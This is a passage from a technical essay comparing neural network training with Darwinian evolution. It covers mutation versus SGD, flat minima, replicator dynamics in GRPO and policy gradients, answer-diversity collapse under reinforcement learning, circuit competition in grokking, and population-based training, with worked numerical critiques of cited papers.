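They explain the success by pointing out that SGD's own steps vary widely. When they froze a partly trained network and compared the gradients from different batches, the gradients from batches of 1,024 images pointed in almost the same direction. With batches of four, the most common angle between two gradients was about 80 degrees. The training set contains about 15,000 separate batches of four, so they argue that a mutation only has to be close to one of many acceptable steps.

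The numbers don't support this explanation. Having 15,000 targets instead of one multiplies the chance of landing within 60 degrees of a target by at most 15,000, to about one in 3 × 10⁶¹³. The batch gradients are also less scattered than they seem. If their errors are independent, two gradients that are 80 degrees apart are each only about 65 degrees from the full gradient. The best of 20 random mutations is typically about 89 degrees from the full gradient.

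A simpler explanation is that about half of all sufficiently small mutations reduce the loss slightly, even if they aren't close to any gradient, and these reductions add up as long as the sideways movement does little harm. The process is slow, however. SGD reached about 85% accuracy after two passes through the training images, while the mutation run used more than 2,000 times as much computation to reach 60%, assuming one gradient step takes as much computation as three trials.

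The experiment also differed from the theorem. The algorithm tried its 20 mutations one after another and kept every one that lowered the loss, not just the best. It scored each one on all 60,000 training images, so the run had no gradient noise. The objection about correlated parameters therefore applies to the experiment, though not to the theorem.

Kucharavy and colleagues also conclude that algorithms gain nothing by averaging mutations. They found that helpful mutations were nearly at right angles to each other, and a statistical test couldn't distinguish these angles from those between random mutations. But they would expect the same result even if averaging helped. Two helpful mutations share a component along the gradient, which with 9,854 parameters would give them a correlation of less than 0.0001, while chance alone produces correlations of about 0.01. Averaging many mutations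 keeps the small shared component and cancels most of the rest, which is how the evolution strategy of Zhang and colleagues got a useful gradient estimate from 10,000 mutants.

### Why SGD tends to end up in flat minima

A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly around it and sharp if the loss rises quickly. Many researchers believe that gradient noise drives SGD out of sharp minima and into flat ones.

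Suppose there are two training examples with losses h(x − 0.1)²/2 and h(x + 0.1)²/2, where h is the curvature. The average loss is lowest at x = 0, but the two examples have slopes of −0.1h and 0.1h there, so SGD never settles. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per batch, x is typically about 0.02 from the minimum if h = 1, and the noise raises the average loss by 0.0003. If h = 10, x is typically 0.1 away and the noise raises the average loss by 0.05. SGD is therefore more likely to leave the sharp valley (h = 10) than the flat one (h = 1) if their sides are equally high.

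Flat minima have another advantage that doesn't depend on noise. With a learning rate above 0.2, each step in the valley with h = 10 overshoots by more than the last, so even gradient descent on all the data can't stay there. The valley with h = 1 remains stable up to a learning rate of 2.

Random mutation can favour flat minima too. At finite β, the algorithm of Whitelam and colleagues eventually visits each setting with a probability proportional to exp(−βU), so it spends more time in the flatter of two equally deep valleys. If the flatter valley has a tenth of the curvature, the algorithm spends about 3.2 times as long there. If the curvature differs that much in each of ten parameters, the ratio is about 100,000.

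But random mutation moves the parameters in directions that SGD's noise doesn't. Suppose we add 2(x − y)² to every training example's loss in the case of x and y. If SGD starts with x = y, it never leaves that line, so its noise is unaffected by how steeply the loss rises on either side. Mutations with σ = 0.1 change x and y separately and raise the added term by 0.04 on average. So a network that is robust to SGD's noise may still be fragile under random mutation.

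### Survival of the flattest

Biologists call a similar effect "survival of the flattest". At high mutation rates, a population on a low, broad fitness peak can outcompete one on a high, narrow peak, because more of its mutated offspring survive.

*Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) describes an experiment with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for limited resources. Each of 40 strains evolved for 1,000 generations at a low mutation rate and, separately, at a rate four times as high. Those from the low-mutation environment tended to copy themselves faster. The experimenters then made the two strains compete in each of the 12 pairs with the largest differences in speed. The faster strain was at least 50% faster in every pair and more than ten times as fast in two. It won every time at low mutation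 rates but always died out at high rates.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose strain A copies itself 10% faster than strain B, but 40% of mutations are lethal in A and only 20% in B. With an average of μ mutations per copy, the growth rates are proportional to 1.1 × exp(−0.4μ) for A and exp(−0.2μ) for B. At μ = 0.1 these are 1.06 and 0.98, so A outgrows B. At μ = 1 they are 0.74 and 0.82, so B outgrows A. The two rates are equal at about μ = 0.48.

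The number of traits matters as well. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a formula for the long-run growth rate on a bell-shaped peak of height f and width s:

λ = f × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2), with ν = σ²/s²

Here d is the number of traits and σ is the mutation scale. One peak might have a height of 1.5 and a width of 1, and another a height of 1 and a width of 10. With ten traits and σ = 0.1, their growth rates are 0.91 and 0.95, so the lower, broader peak wins. If σ is reduced to 0.01, the rates become 1.43 and 0.995, and the higher peak wins easily. With a thousand traits, the broader peak wins even at σ = 0.01.

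Wilke and Adami noted in 2003 that virologists had no clear direct evidence of survival of the flattest in viruses, but Harris cites a later virus experiment that confirmed the prediction. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* reports that lethal mutations became rarer as neural networks that reproduce evolved at a high mutation rate, and takes this as evidence of the same effect.

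*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* argues that survival of the flattest is a case of survival of the fittest, despite its name. When mutations are common, a genotype's robustness to them is part of its fitness, so the flattest genotype can also be the fittest.

Kucharavy and colleagues compare SGD's preference for flat minima with an effect seen in digital organisms. In both cases, random changes work against a solution whose neighbours are poor, but the mechanisms differ. A strain of digital organisms loses because too many of its members are poor mutants, which lowers the average growth of the whole strain. An SGD run has no population, so a minimum with a better average around it cannot displace the one the run is in. The run leaves a sharp minimum because its own steps carry it out. Evolution strategies are a closer match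 because they score a network by the average performance of its mutants.

### Flatness and performance on new data

Researchers became interested in flat minima because they hoped flatness would explain generalization, a network's performance on data it was not trained on. An early argument was that a flat minimum needs less precise parameters and so corresponds to a simpler description of the data.

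The same function can have both a flat and a sharp minimum. A toy network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂ gives the same outputs with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3 as with w₁ = 20 and w₂ = 0.3. If the right answer for an input of 1 is 6, both versions have a loss of zero. Raising w₂ by 0.1 changes the first version's output to 6.2 and its loss to 0.02, but changes the second version's output to 8 and its loss to 2. The second version is far more fragile under mutation, yet the two generalise equally well because they are the same function. Comparisons of flatness therefore need to correct for scale, which is why Kucharavy and colleagues normalised each layer.

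They then used SGD to train three types of network on eight of the ten digits. The first type was wide and trained on small batches with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. The other two, one wide and one narrow, trained on large batches without dropout. The first type had the flattest minima and performed better when the researchers corrupted the images or the network's internal features. When they introduced the two missing digits, the flatter networks kept their advantage on the original eight, but they did no better on the new digits at first and didn't learn them faster.

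Kucharavy and colleagues conclude that flatness reflects redundancy, meaning that the network has several ways to recognise each digit and can lose some of them and still recognise it. This fits the comparison with survival of the flattest, which also favours robustness to damage over peak performance. However, the experiment can't isolate the effect of flatness, because the types also differed in batch size and dropout, and dropout itself trains a network to cope with missing features. Recognising digits that were absent from training is also a much harder test than the usual one, which uses new images of familiar digits.

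In their experiments, smaller batches led to flatter minima, while longer training did not. But the exact form of the noise may not matter much for generalisation. Kucharavy and colleagues cite work in which its distribution made little difference, and other work in which networks trained on large batches generalised as well as those trained with SGD. If so, correlated parameters are a sound objection to the claim that the two processes are mathematically equivalent, but they don't show that the processes would produce networks of different quality.

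### Whether random sampling finds similar networks

One way to test how much the training method matters is to draw random parameters until a network happens to fit the training data, then compare that network with one trained by SGD.

In 2021, Mingard and colleagues estimated how likely SGD was to arrive at each function, meaning each way of labelling a set of test examples, and compared this with the probability of getting the same function from random parameters that fit the training data. They calculated an approximation of the second probability because direct sampling would take too long. The two probabilities were strongly correlated across several datasets and types of network. Random sampling also strongly favoured simple functions with few errors. They concluded that networks generalise mainly because most of the parameter settings that fit the data give good functions, although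 batch size and other training choices had smaller effects.

In 2023, Chiang and colleagues sampled networks directly, using an algorithm that guesses parameters until the network gets every training example right. On very small training sets, the resulting networks were about as accurate on new data as those trained with SGD. The method is impractical for much larger sets, because the chance of guessing a suitable network shrinks too quickly. If a random network has an even chance of labelling each image correctly, about one in a million gets 20 images right, and only one in 10³⁰ gets 100 right.

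A theoretical result from 2025 suggests that the agreement between guessing and SGD may not extend to all large networks. Alexander and colleagues studied matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network that multiplies several matrices together. They proved that guessing generalises worse as the matrices get wider, and that with wide matrices it does worse than gradient descent. But guessing generalises better as the number of matrices increases. Similar results from guessing and SGD on small problems therefore don't show that the search method is unimportant in a wide network. Even where the two agree, this isn't evidence that SGD works like evolution, because guesses are independent of each other and so involve no inheritance.

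## Reinforcement learning as competition among sampled behaviours

So far the candidates for selection have been whole networks, or settings of their parameters. Reinforcement learning suggests another kind of candidate, the answers a network could give to a question. After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further by having it answer questions and scoring its answers. Each possible answer has a probability, and training raises the probabilities of answers that score well. Because the probabilities add up to 1, one answer's probability can rise only if others fall, much like the shares of competing types in a population.

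### Scoring a group of answers

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token at random according to probabilities it has calculated. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes how to train the model on tasks with checkable answers. The model writes an answer, a program such as a unit test or a proof checker gives it a reward, and an update to the model makes successful answers more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

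An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward. Policy gradient methods make sampled behaviours more likely when their advantage is positive. PPO estimates the average with a second network, while GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and uses the group's own average. According to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation:

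advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one of four answers is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) points out that training on an answer that scored below the mean makes it less likely. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

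In GRPO, as in natural selection, only relative success counts. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) works out one consequence. Engineers who want varied answers might give every member of a group a bonus whenever the group as a whole does well. The bonus raises each reward and the group's mean by the same amount, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the mean. Likewise, selection within a population can't favour a trait for a benefit that everyone shares equally.

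### Deriving the replicator equation

A network's last layer gives each option a number called a logit, written y. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

πₐ = exp(yₐ) / Σ exp(y_b)

An answer is really a long series of such choices, but the mathematics is simplest if each complete behaviour is one option with its own logit. Taking the logarithm of both sides and differentiating over time gives

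π̇ₐ/πₐ = ẏₐ − Σ π_b ẏ_b

where a dot means a rate of change. The last term is the average rate at which the logits change, weighted by probability. Now suppose every logit rises at a rate equal to its behaviour's advantage, rₐ − r̄, where r̄ is the average reward. The average advantage is zero, so the last term vanishes and leaves the replicator equation:

π̇ₐ = πₐ(rₐ − r̄)

For example, a model might have three behaviours with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 0 and 1. The average reward is 0.1, so the probabilities of the two unrewarded behaviours fall at rates of 0.07 and 0.02, and the probability of the rewarded one rises at a rate of 0.09.

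### What the ordinary policy gradient does instead

The ordinary policy gradient does not raise each logit by its advantage. It moves the logits up the gradient of the average reward, and the slope of the average reward for one logit is πₐAₐ, where A is the advantage. Putting this into the softmax formula gives

π̇ₐ = πₐ(πₐAₐ − Σ π_b²A_b)

In the example, the rare behaviour now grows at 0.013, about a seventh of its rate under the replicator equation. The second behaviour also grows, at about 0.005, although its reward is zero. Its logit is falling, but the logit of the first behaviour is falling faster. Under the replicator equation, a behaviour with a below-average reward never grows.

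The rarer a behaviour is, the more the replicator equation and the policy gradient differ. Suppose two behaviours have rewards of 1 and 0, and the better one starts with a probability of 0.1%. Its probability reaches 50% after 6.9 units of time under the replicator equation and after about 506 under the policy gradient. If it starts at one in a million, the times are 13.8 and about 500,000. A mutant that doubles every generation does so even when it is rare, but the policy gradient hardly increases the probability of a rare behaviour.

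This slowness comes from sampling. A behaviour that makes up a tenth of the samples gets about a tenth as many direct updates as one that appears every time. To follow the replicator equation from samples, an algorithm has to make each of those updates ten times as large. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this correction makes the updates noisier.

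Recent papers on language models vary in how carefully they distinguish policy gradient updates from the replicator equation. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) says that GRPO is "like a *natural selection*" and gives the replicator equation. But its equation for GRPO, which divides answers into good and bad, contains the square of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a bad answer, while the replicator equation contains p(1 − p) itself. When 1% of answers are good, squaring reduces this factor from about 0.01 to 0.0001. GRPO partly offsets this reduction by dividing by the standard deviation, which is then about 0.1, so the advantages become ten times larger. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) uses the replicator equation because it is easier to solve, and calls it an "idealized simplification" of what policy gradient updates do.

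### From learning theory to neural networks

The link between learning and the replicator equation predates language models. In *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) studied a psychological model from the 1950s in which a learner becomes more likely to repeat an action that paid off. In a simple rule of this kind, the chosen action's probability moves towards 1 by a fraction αr of the remaining distance, where r is the reward, and the other actions' probabilities shrink so that the total stays at 1.

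With α = 0.1 and the same three behaviours, the learner picks the third one 10% of the time, and each time it does, that behaviour's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.19. The other two earn nothing, so picking them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The third behaviour's probability therefore rises by an average of 0.009 per choice, which is α times the 0.09 from the replicator equation. Börgers and Sarin showed that the learning model converges to the replicator equation in the limit of continuous time, although the abstract of their working paper says this holds only under certain conditions. They called the result, which describes one learner and no population, a "non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory".

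The simple rule has something like genetic drift. If two actions always earn a reward of 1, the replicator equation predicts no change in their probabilities. But each choice makes the chosen action more likely next time, so a learner with a fixed step size eventually settles on one of them by chance.

Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2016), in *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization*, extended several properties of the replicator equation to a wider class of learning rules. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) then applied the equation to neural networks in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*. In their example, a player wins by choosing the same side of a coin as an opponent, who plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the switch, a policy gradient player has almost stopped playing tails, so it relearns tails slowly.

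Hennes and colleagues removed the extra factor of πₐ by changing one line of the algorithm. Their version, NeuRD, learned faster than the policy gradient in two small versions of poker and a bidding game, including when they reversed the rewards partway through training. They also proved that NeuRD applies the natural gradient at the softmax and the ordinary gradient everywhere else in the network. This fits the earlier result that selection between two types follows the natural gradient exactly, and it means that the usual policy gradient is further from natural selection than NeuRD is.

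### Loss of diversity among answers

Under the replicator equation, two behaviours with the same reward keep the same ratio to each other, but the policy gradient shifts the ratio towards whichever is already more common. Suppose a question has two right answers, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and a wrong one with 0.1. By the time the policy gradient has reduced the wrong answer's probability to 0.001, the first right answer has gone from twice as common as the second to about ten times as common, even though a checker would give both the same reward.

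Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, overstate the effect when they argue that this makes collapse onto a few outcomes inevitable, even when the rewards are equal. If every outcome earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and nothing changes. The drift in the example needs some wrong answers to keep the advantages above zero.

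Their experiments do show severe collapse. In one, an agent moved around a grid in which 35 paths led to one goal and 7 to another, with equal rewards. Trained with GRPO, the agent found both goals early on but ended up choosing the one with 35 paths almost every time. They also trained language models on puzzles with many valid solutions. After GRPO, the models could produce 16% of the valid solutions to puzzles about causes, 32% for three-dimensional structures and 10% for logical rules. Sinha and colleagues then divided each reward by how often that outcome appeared in the group. This gave rare outcomes a selective advantage and raised the shares to 44%, 90% and 61%.

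*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) finds a similar narrowing on mathematics. In 16 answers to each competition problem, the model used an average of 15.6 different openings before reinforcement learning and 3.2 after it. Nearly all of the trained model's answers began with "Alright, I have this problem". This may be a case of hitchhiking, because GRPO rewards each answer as a whole.

Huang, Xu and Li go further in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), claiming that narrowing eventually ruins performance. They report that accuracy improved under GRPO and several related training methods, then often fell abruptly. They tried to prevent this by prompting the model with four different solution methods for each problem and penalising any that grew faster than the rest. On 30 problems from a 2026 competition, one model trained this way had an accuracy of 56.7%, compared with 43.3%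 for the best standard training method. The prompts alone gave little or no improvement, which suggests that the gain came from preserving several solution methods.

Engineers often try to limit such changes with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The optimal policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The replicator equation would turn the original model into the same policy after a time of 1/β, so the penalty amounts to stopping selection early. If β is 0.1 and one answer earns 1 more than another, its probability relative to the other still grows by a factor of about 22,000. Many implementations drop the penalty.

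Rewarding novelty can also restore some variety. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) describes training a language model on questions without known answers, rewarding each answer that agrees with the majority of the model's own answers. With this reward alone, the answers became short and repetitive and stayed that way. When the researchers also rewarded novelty and encouraged randomness, variety and accuracy both recovered. The paper compares the majority reward to selection and novelty to variation.

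### Adding behaviours or amplifying them

A behaviour with a probability of zero stays at zero under both equations. In this simple model, then, reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that the network already has some chance of producing. Researchers disagree about whether the same is true of real language models. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only amplifies existing behaviours, the trained model should do better with one attempt, but the base model should catch up when both get many attempts.

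*Flat-RLVR* (2026) found that GRPO's advantage over the base model shrank as the number of attempts grew, and sometimes disappeared. The GRPO-trained model failed on 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and newly solved 5.4%. In a smaller test in *What Broke & Why* (2026), the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the 10 problems that the base model had failed to solve, but the paper did not test much longer training, for which other researchers claim larger gains.

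However, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems the base model had failed to solve became solvable during training. It attributes the overall decline to updates on problems the model could already solve, which narrow its answers without teaching it anything new. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* also provides evidence against pure amplification. Making the base model favour its own likely answers more strongly didn't consistently reproduce the gains from training. Replacing a small fraction of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices worked better, and the base model with these replacements solved more problems in 256 attempts than the trained model did.

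These tests can't fully settle the question, because a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem will fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time. Amplification can also produce something that looks new. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, so that it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will succeed about 35% of the time. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined. Natural selection doesn't create variants either, but mutation and recombination keep supplying them.

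The lost problems are harder to explain. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that training helps when the most common answer is right, but can eliminate rarer right answers. Yet if a question has only one right answer, its probability always rises under both equations, so something they leave out must be lowering it.

### Behaviours that share parameters

The most likely cause is that the answers share parameters. In the equations, each behaviour has its own logit, which training can change without affecting the others. In a neural network, the same parameters produce every answer to every question, so reinforcing one answer can raise or lower the probability of another.

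Huang and colleagues measure this with a coupling between answers. For each answer i, let Uᵢ be the list of slopes of its log probability, one for each parameter. An update on answer j then changes the log probability of answer i by about

η Aⱼ (Uᵢ·Uⱼ)

where η is the learning rate and the dot product multiplies matching slopes and adds up the results. Suppose there are two parameters, and three answers have slopes of (2, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 1). If the first answer has an advantage of 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, an update on it raises the second answer's probability by about 22% and lowers the third's by about 10%. The rewards of the second and third answers have no effect on this. In a language model that Huang and colleagues examined, correct answers that used the same solution method mostly reinforced each other, while those that used different methods had little effect on each other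 or suppressed each other.

They derive an equation like the replicator equation for answers within a group, but in it an answer's fitness is the sum of the effects that updates on all the other answers, across every training question, have on it, rather than its own reward. A correct but specialised method can therefore decline when training on other questions favours a more general one. Their proof that a single strategy eventually takes over is weaker evidence than their experiments, because it relies on strong assumptions, including that these effects stay nearly constant while the probabilities change.

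An update on one answer changes the network that produces all the answers. Organisms also affect each other's success, by competing or cooperating, but an organism doesn't rewrite the genomes of others when it reproduces.

Sampling is another difference. Every living member of a rare type has a chance to reproduce, but training can't directly reinforce an answer that the model never writes. If a right answer has a probability of one in a million and each group contains 16 answers, it will appear in about one group in 62,500. Until then, its probability can rise only through parameters it shares with answers that the model does write. (Whether an answer counts as an individual that reproduces is a further question, since the model writes each one afresh.)

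### The contrast with pretraining

In pretraining, the training text supplies the right continuation, so the model doesn't have to find it by sampling. Suppose the three options from the first example are possible next words, and the text continues with the third, which has a probability of 0.1. The loss is −log π₃, and gradient descent raises the third logit by 0.9 and lowers the others by 0.7 and 0.2, all times the learning rate. The third word's probability then grows at a rate of 0.134, which is ten times as fast as under the policy gradient, and the ratio would be a million if the word's probability were one in a million.

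Pretraining also preserves variety that reinforcement learning would remove. If a phrase continues with "tea" in 60% of documents and "coffee" in 40%, the loss is lowest when the model gives the two words those probabilities. If reinforcement learning instead gives "tea" a reward of 1 and "coffee" 0.9, the average reward is highest when the model always writes "tea". Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by how common the outcome is, which removes this difference. In their equations, the logits then change as they would in pretraining on text where each answer appears in proportion to its reward.

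## Whether anything reproduces during training

The replicator equation can describe the answers of a single network, so an answer's share can grow without offspring, but Darwinian selection in the strict sense requires them. Godfrey-Smith compares two versions of Lewontin's conditions. The 1970 version mentions different rates of survival and reproduction, while the 1980 version requires different variants to leave different numbers of offspring. The heredity condition is easier to satisfy, because offspring don't have to be accurate copies. They only have to resemble their parents more than randomly chosen individuals from the two generations resemble each other.

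Whether training is Darwinian therefore depends on what counts as an individual. The individuals could be versions of a network at successive training steps, mechanisms inside the network, its answers, or whole networks that engineers compare with one another.

### One network from step to step

If each version of a network counts as the offspring of the one before, heredity is nearly perfect. But each version has exactly one offspring, and no other versions exist at the same time, so there is no variation within a generation.

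Training a large model usually involves many copies of it. Each copy calculates the gradient on its own share of the batch, the machines average the results, and every copy then takes the same step. This keeps the copies identical, so there is no variation among them for selection to act on.

### Circuits that compete inside a network

A network can contain several mechanisms, called circuits, that work on the same task and add their outputs together. Suppose two circuits contribute a and b to an output that should be 1, and the loss is (1 − a − b)²/2. When both contributions are zero, the loss falls at a rate of 1 as either one grows. If a reaches 0.9 while b is still zero, the loss falls at a rate of only 0.1 as b grows. The first circuit has removed most of the error that would have made the second one grow, much as one species can eat most of another's food.

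The best-known example is grokking, in which a network gets every training example right but does badly on new ones, then becomes accurate on those after much more training. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute this to two kinds of circuit. One memorises the training examples and forms quickly. The other applies a general rule and forms slowly, but it is more efficient, meaning it gives equally confident answers with smaller parameters.

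Efficiency matters because of weight decay. Once the network gets every training example right, it can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident, which tends to enlarge its parameters. Weight decay counters this with a penalty that grows with the square of the parameter norm, a measure of the parameters' overall size. If the memorising circuit needs a norm of 10 for a certain level of confidence and the general circuit needs 5, the memorising circuit incurs four times the penalty. Training therefore strengthens the general circuit and weakens the memorising one.

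A memorising circuit has to store every new training example, so it should become less efficient as the training set grows, while a general rule should not. Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised, and found that these networks needed larger parameters to reach the same confidence when they had more examples. In networks that relied almost entirely on the general rule, the number of examples did not affect the parameter size needed.

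The theory also implies that memorising is more efficient when the training set is small enough. Varma and colleagues took a network that had learned the general rule and kept training it on a subset of the same examples. When the subset was below a certain size, the network's accuracy on the remaining examples fell sharply to nearly zero. Changing the strength of the weight decay did not move this threshold. Near the threshold, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. In at least 6 of 200 runs with training sets slightly above the threshold, the network ended up with intermediate accuracy, 83% in one case.

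In a simplified model from the same paper, whether the losing circuit disappears depends on how quickly a circuit's output grows with its parameters. In a circuit with one layer, doubling the parameters doubles the output. If the memorising circuit has a norm of 10 and the general circuit a norm of 5, the penalty is lowest when the general circuit supplies 80% of the output and the memorising circuit supplies 20%. With two or more layers, doubling the parameters at least quadruples the output, and the penalty is lowest when the general circuit supplies all of it.

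Varma and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation of grokking is incomplete, because grokking also occurs without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent itself may also favour efficient circuits, though more weakly. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) reports that general solutions occupy far more of the parameter space than memorising ones. A network that wandered among solutions would then tend to find a general one even without competition between circuits. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that models that had grokked reasoned along the same paths as models that hadn't, and that grokking only brought memorised facts into circuits that already existed. Those results come from models that reuse parameters, and may not apply to standard ones.

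### Head starts and fitness

*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment in explicitly ecological terms. Networks that learn modular addition arrange the numbers in circles, and each circle has them in a different order. With 59 numbers there are 29 possible circles. The random initial parameters contain a faint version of every circle, but only three to five survive training.

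Circles that were stronger at the start survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85. When the researchers made one circle much stronger than the rest before training, it almost always survived. Initial strength is closer to the number of individuals a species starts with than to fitness, although the researchers call it a measure of fitness. The circles are mathematically equivalent ways of representing the numbers, so a circle that wins because it started stronger was lucky. Efficiency in the theory of Varma and colleagues is a better counterpart of fitness, because it is a property of the circuit itself.

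Ding and colleagues also used initial strength and initial growth together to predict which circles would survive, with 83.8% accuracy. But if 3 to 5 of 29 circles survive, predicting that every circle will die is right 83% to 90% of the time, so the result means little unless they balanced the groups of surviving and dying circles.

Other findings fit the ecological comparison better. More circles survived when the network used more numbers to represent each input, which Ding and colleagues compare to an environment with more resources. Without weight decay, all the circles survived and the network did not generalise. The circles also depended on one another, since a network left with only one couldn't do the task, while three brought the loss close to zero.

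Timing can decide the outcome too. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a "kinetic competition" between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises. Models trained on fewer than about 94 tasks memorised them, and those trained on more developed the generalising circuit, with few cases in between. Changing the course of training could move this threshold, even with the same architecture.

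### Whether growth is reproduction

A circuit can grow the way a population does. In the simplified model of Varma and colleagues, a circuit's strength is the product of two parameters, w = uv. Each parameter's gradient is proportional to the other parameter, so once u and v are about equal, w grows at a rate proportional to its own size. Suppose the loss always falls by 1 for each unit of w, and u starts at 0. The circuit reaches a strength of 1 after 3.0 units of time if v starts at 0.1, and after 5.3 if v starts at 0.01.

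Bacteria and money in a savings account both grow at a rate proportional to their current amount, but only bacteria reproduce, creating new individuals that can differ from their parents. When a bacterium divides, one of the two cells may acquire a mutation that the other lacks, and selection can then favour either. A circuit that doubles in strength is still one circuit, with larger parameters. A network may contain several circuits that do the same thing, but SGD has no operation that copies the parameters of one circuit into another.

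Circuits can also appear without a parent. Ding and colleagues started training with two strong circles and all the others reduced to almost nothing. The strongest circle always survived, but training sometimes revived one of the nearly absent circles instead of keeping the second strongest, whereas an extinct species cannot return in this way.

The equations show the same difference. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey, every term in a species' growth includes the size of its own population. If that is zero, it stays zero. Ding and colleagues tried equations of this general type on their circles, but the fitted versions soon became unstable when used to predict a whole training run. A simpler equation worked well:

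dx/dt = Ax + b

Here x lists the strengths of the circles, the matrix A gives the effect of each circle on the others, and b is a list of constants. Under this equation, a circle with a strength of zero can start to grow because of its constant or because other circles increase it. The good fit is only modest evidence about how the circles interact, since an equation with so many adjustable numbers can match many curves. Even so, a version with most of these numbers set to zero fit nearly as well.

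### Whether an answer has offspring

The answers a language model gives during reinforcement learning are a more promising case. They vary, and the kinds that earn high rewards become more common. If a rewarded answer happens to contain an unusual step, the update also makes that step more likely in future answers. But the model writes each answer from its parameters rather than copying it from earlier ones.

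If a certain kind of answer makes up 10% of samples and an update raises this to 10.1%, about 101 of the next thousand answers will be of this kind instead of 100. Only about one of them exists because of the earlier answers, and nobody can tell which. Measuring heredity requires pairing offspring with their parents, which can't be done here.

Biology has loose kinds of parenthood too. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins fold in the same wrong way, so it passes on its shape but no material. The philosopher Daniel Dennett goes further in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), arguing that words reproduce even though a child may have to hear a word several times before learning it, which gives the child's copy several parents. By this standard, a batch of rewarded answers could jointly be parents of later ones.

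Some later answers would still have no parents. When training makes one wrong answer less likely, others become more likely, including answers that the model has never written. A new answer may therefore appear only because an unrelated one failed. In nature, the death of a competitor can help only existing animals to reproduce.

### Sets of networks

Engineers often train several networks that differ only in their random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. They keep the best one and delete the rest. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar case in biology, in which individuals of one type die of disease more often than those of another and none reproduce. He calls this culling, and largely agrees with those who treat it as part of natural selection but not enough by itself.

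If a company then runs the best network on ten thousand servers, that network does get copied because of its score. This amounts to one generation of breeding. The process goes no further unless the copies start to differ and the company chooses among them again.

Searches for good hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) can go beyond culling. Trying 20 learning rates and keeping the best is still only culling. But if engineers then try 20 new values close to the best one, and another 20 close to the best of those, each new setting resembles an earlier one, and better settings have more successors. The settings then meet Lewontin's conditions, even though every network starts from new random parameters and inherits nothing from earlier networks.

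In population-based training, which researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2017, whole networks meet the conditions. A typical version works like this:

1. Train a group of networks in parallel by gradient descent, each with its own hyperparameters.
2. After a while, score them all and replace the worst with copies of the best, including their hyperparameters.
3. Change the copies' hyperparameters at random, for instance by multiplying the learning rate by 0.8 or 1.2.
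4. Continue training and repeat.

The networks vary, the copies inherit both parameters and hyperparameters, and the best networks leave two copies while the worst leave none. This is Darwinian selection in the strict sense, and it is also breeding, because the engineers choose the score that ranks the networks.

The Price equation can separate the effect of selection from that of gradient descent. Suppose ten networks have accuracies of 50%, 51% and so on up to 59%, and copies of the best two replace the worst two. The average rises from 54.5% to 56.1%, and this increase of 1.6 points is the covariance term, which is always zero for a single network. If gradient descent then improves every network by 5 points, that belongs to the second term. Most of the improvement in this example therefore comes from ordinary training, and selection matters more for the hyperparameters. (A poor learning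 rate can still spread by hitchhiking, if it belongs to a network that had a lucky start.)

Godfrey-Smith doesn't require Darwinian variation to be random, so the fact that gradient descent makes well-directed changes doesn't rule them out. He allows that selection may explain less when variation isn't random, and it does explain less in gradient descent.

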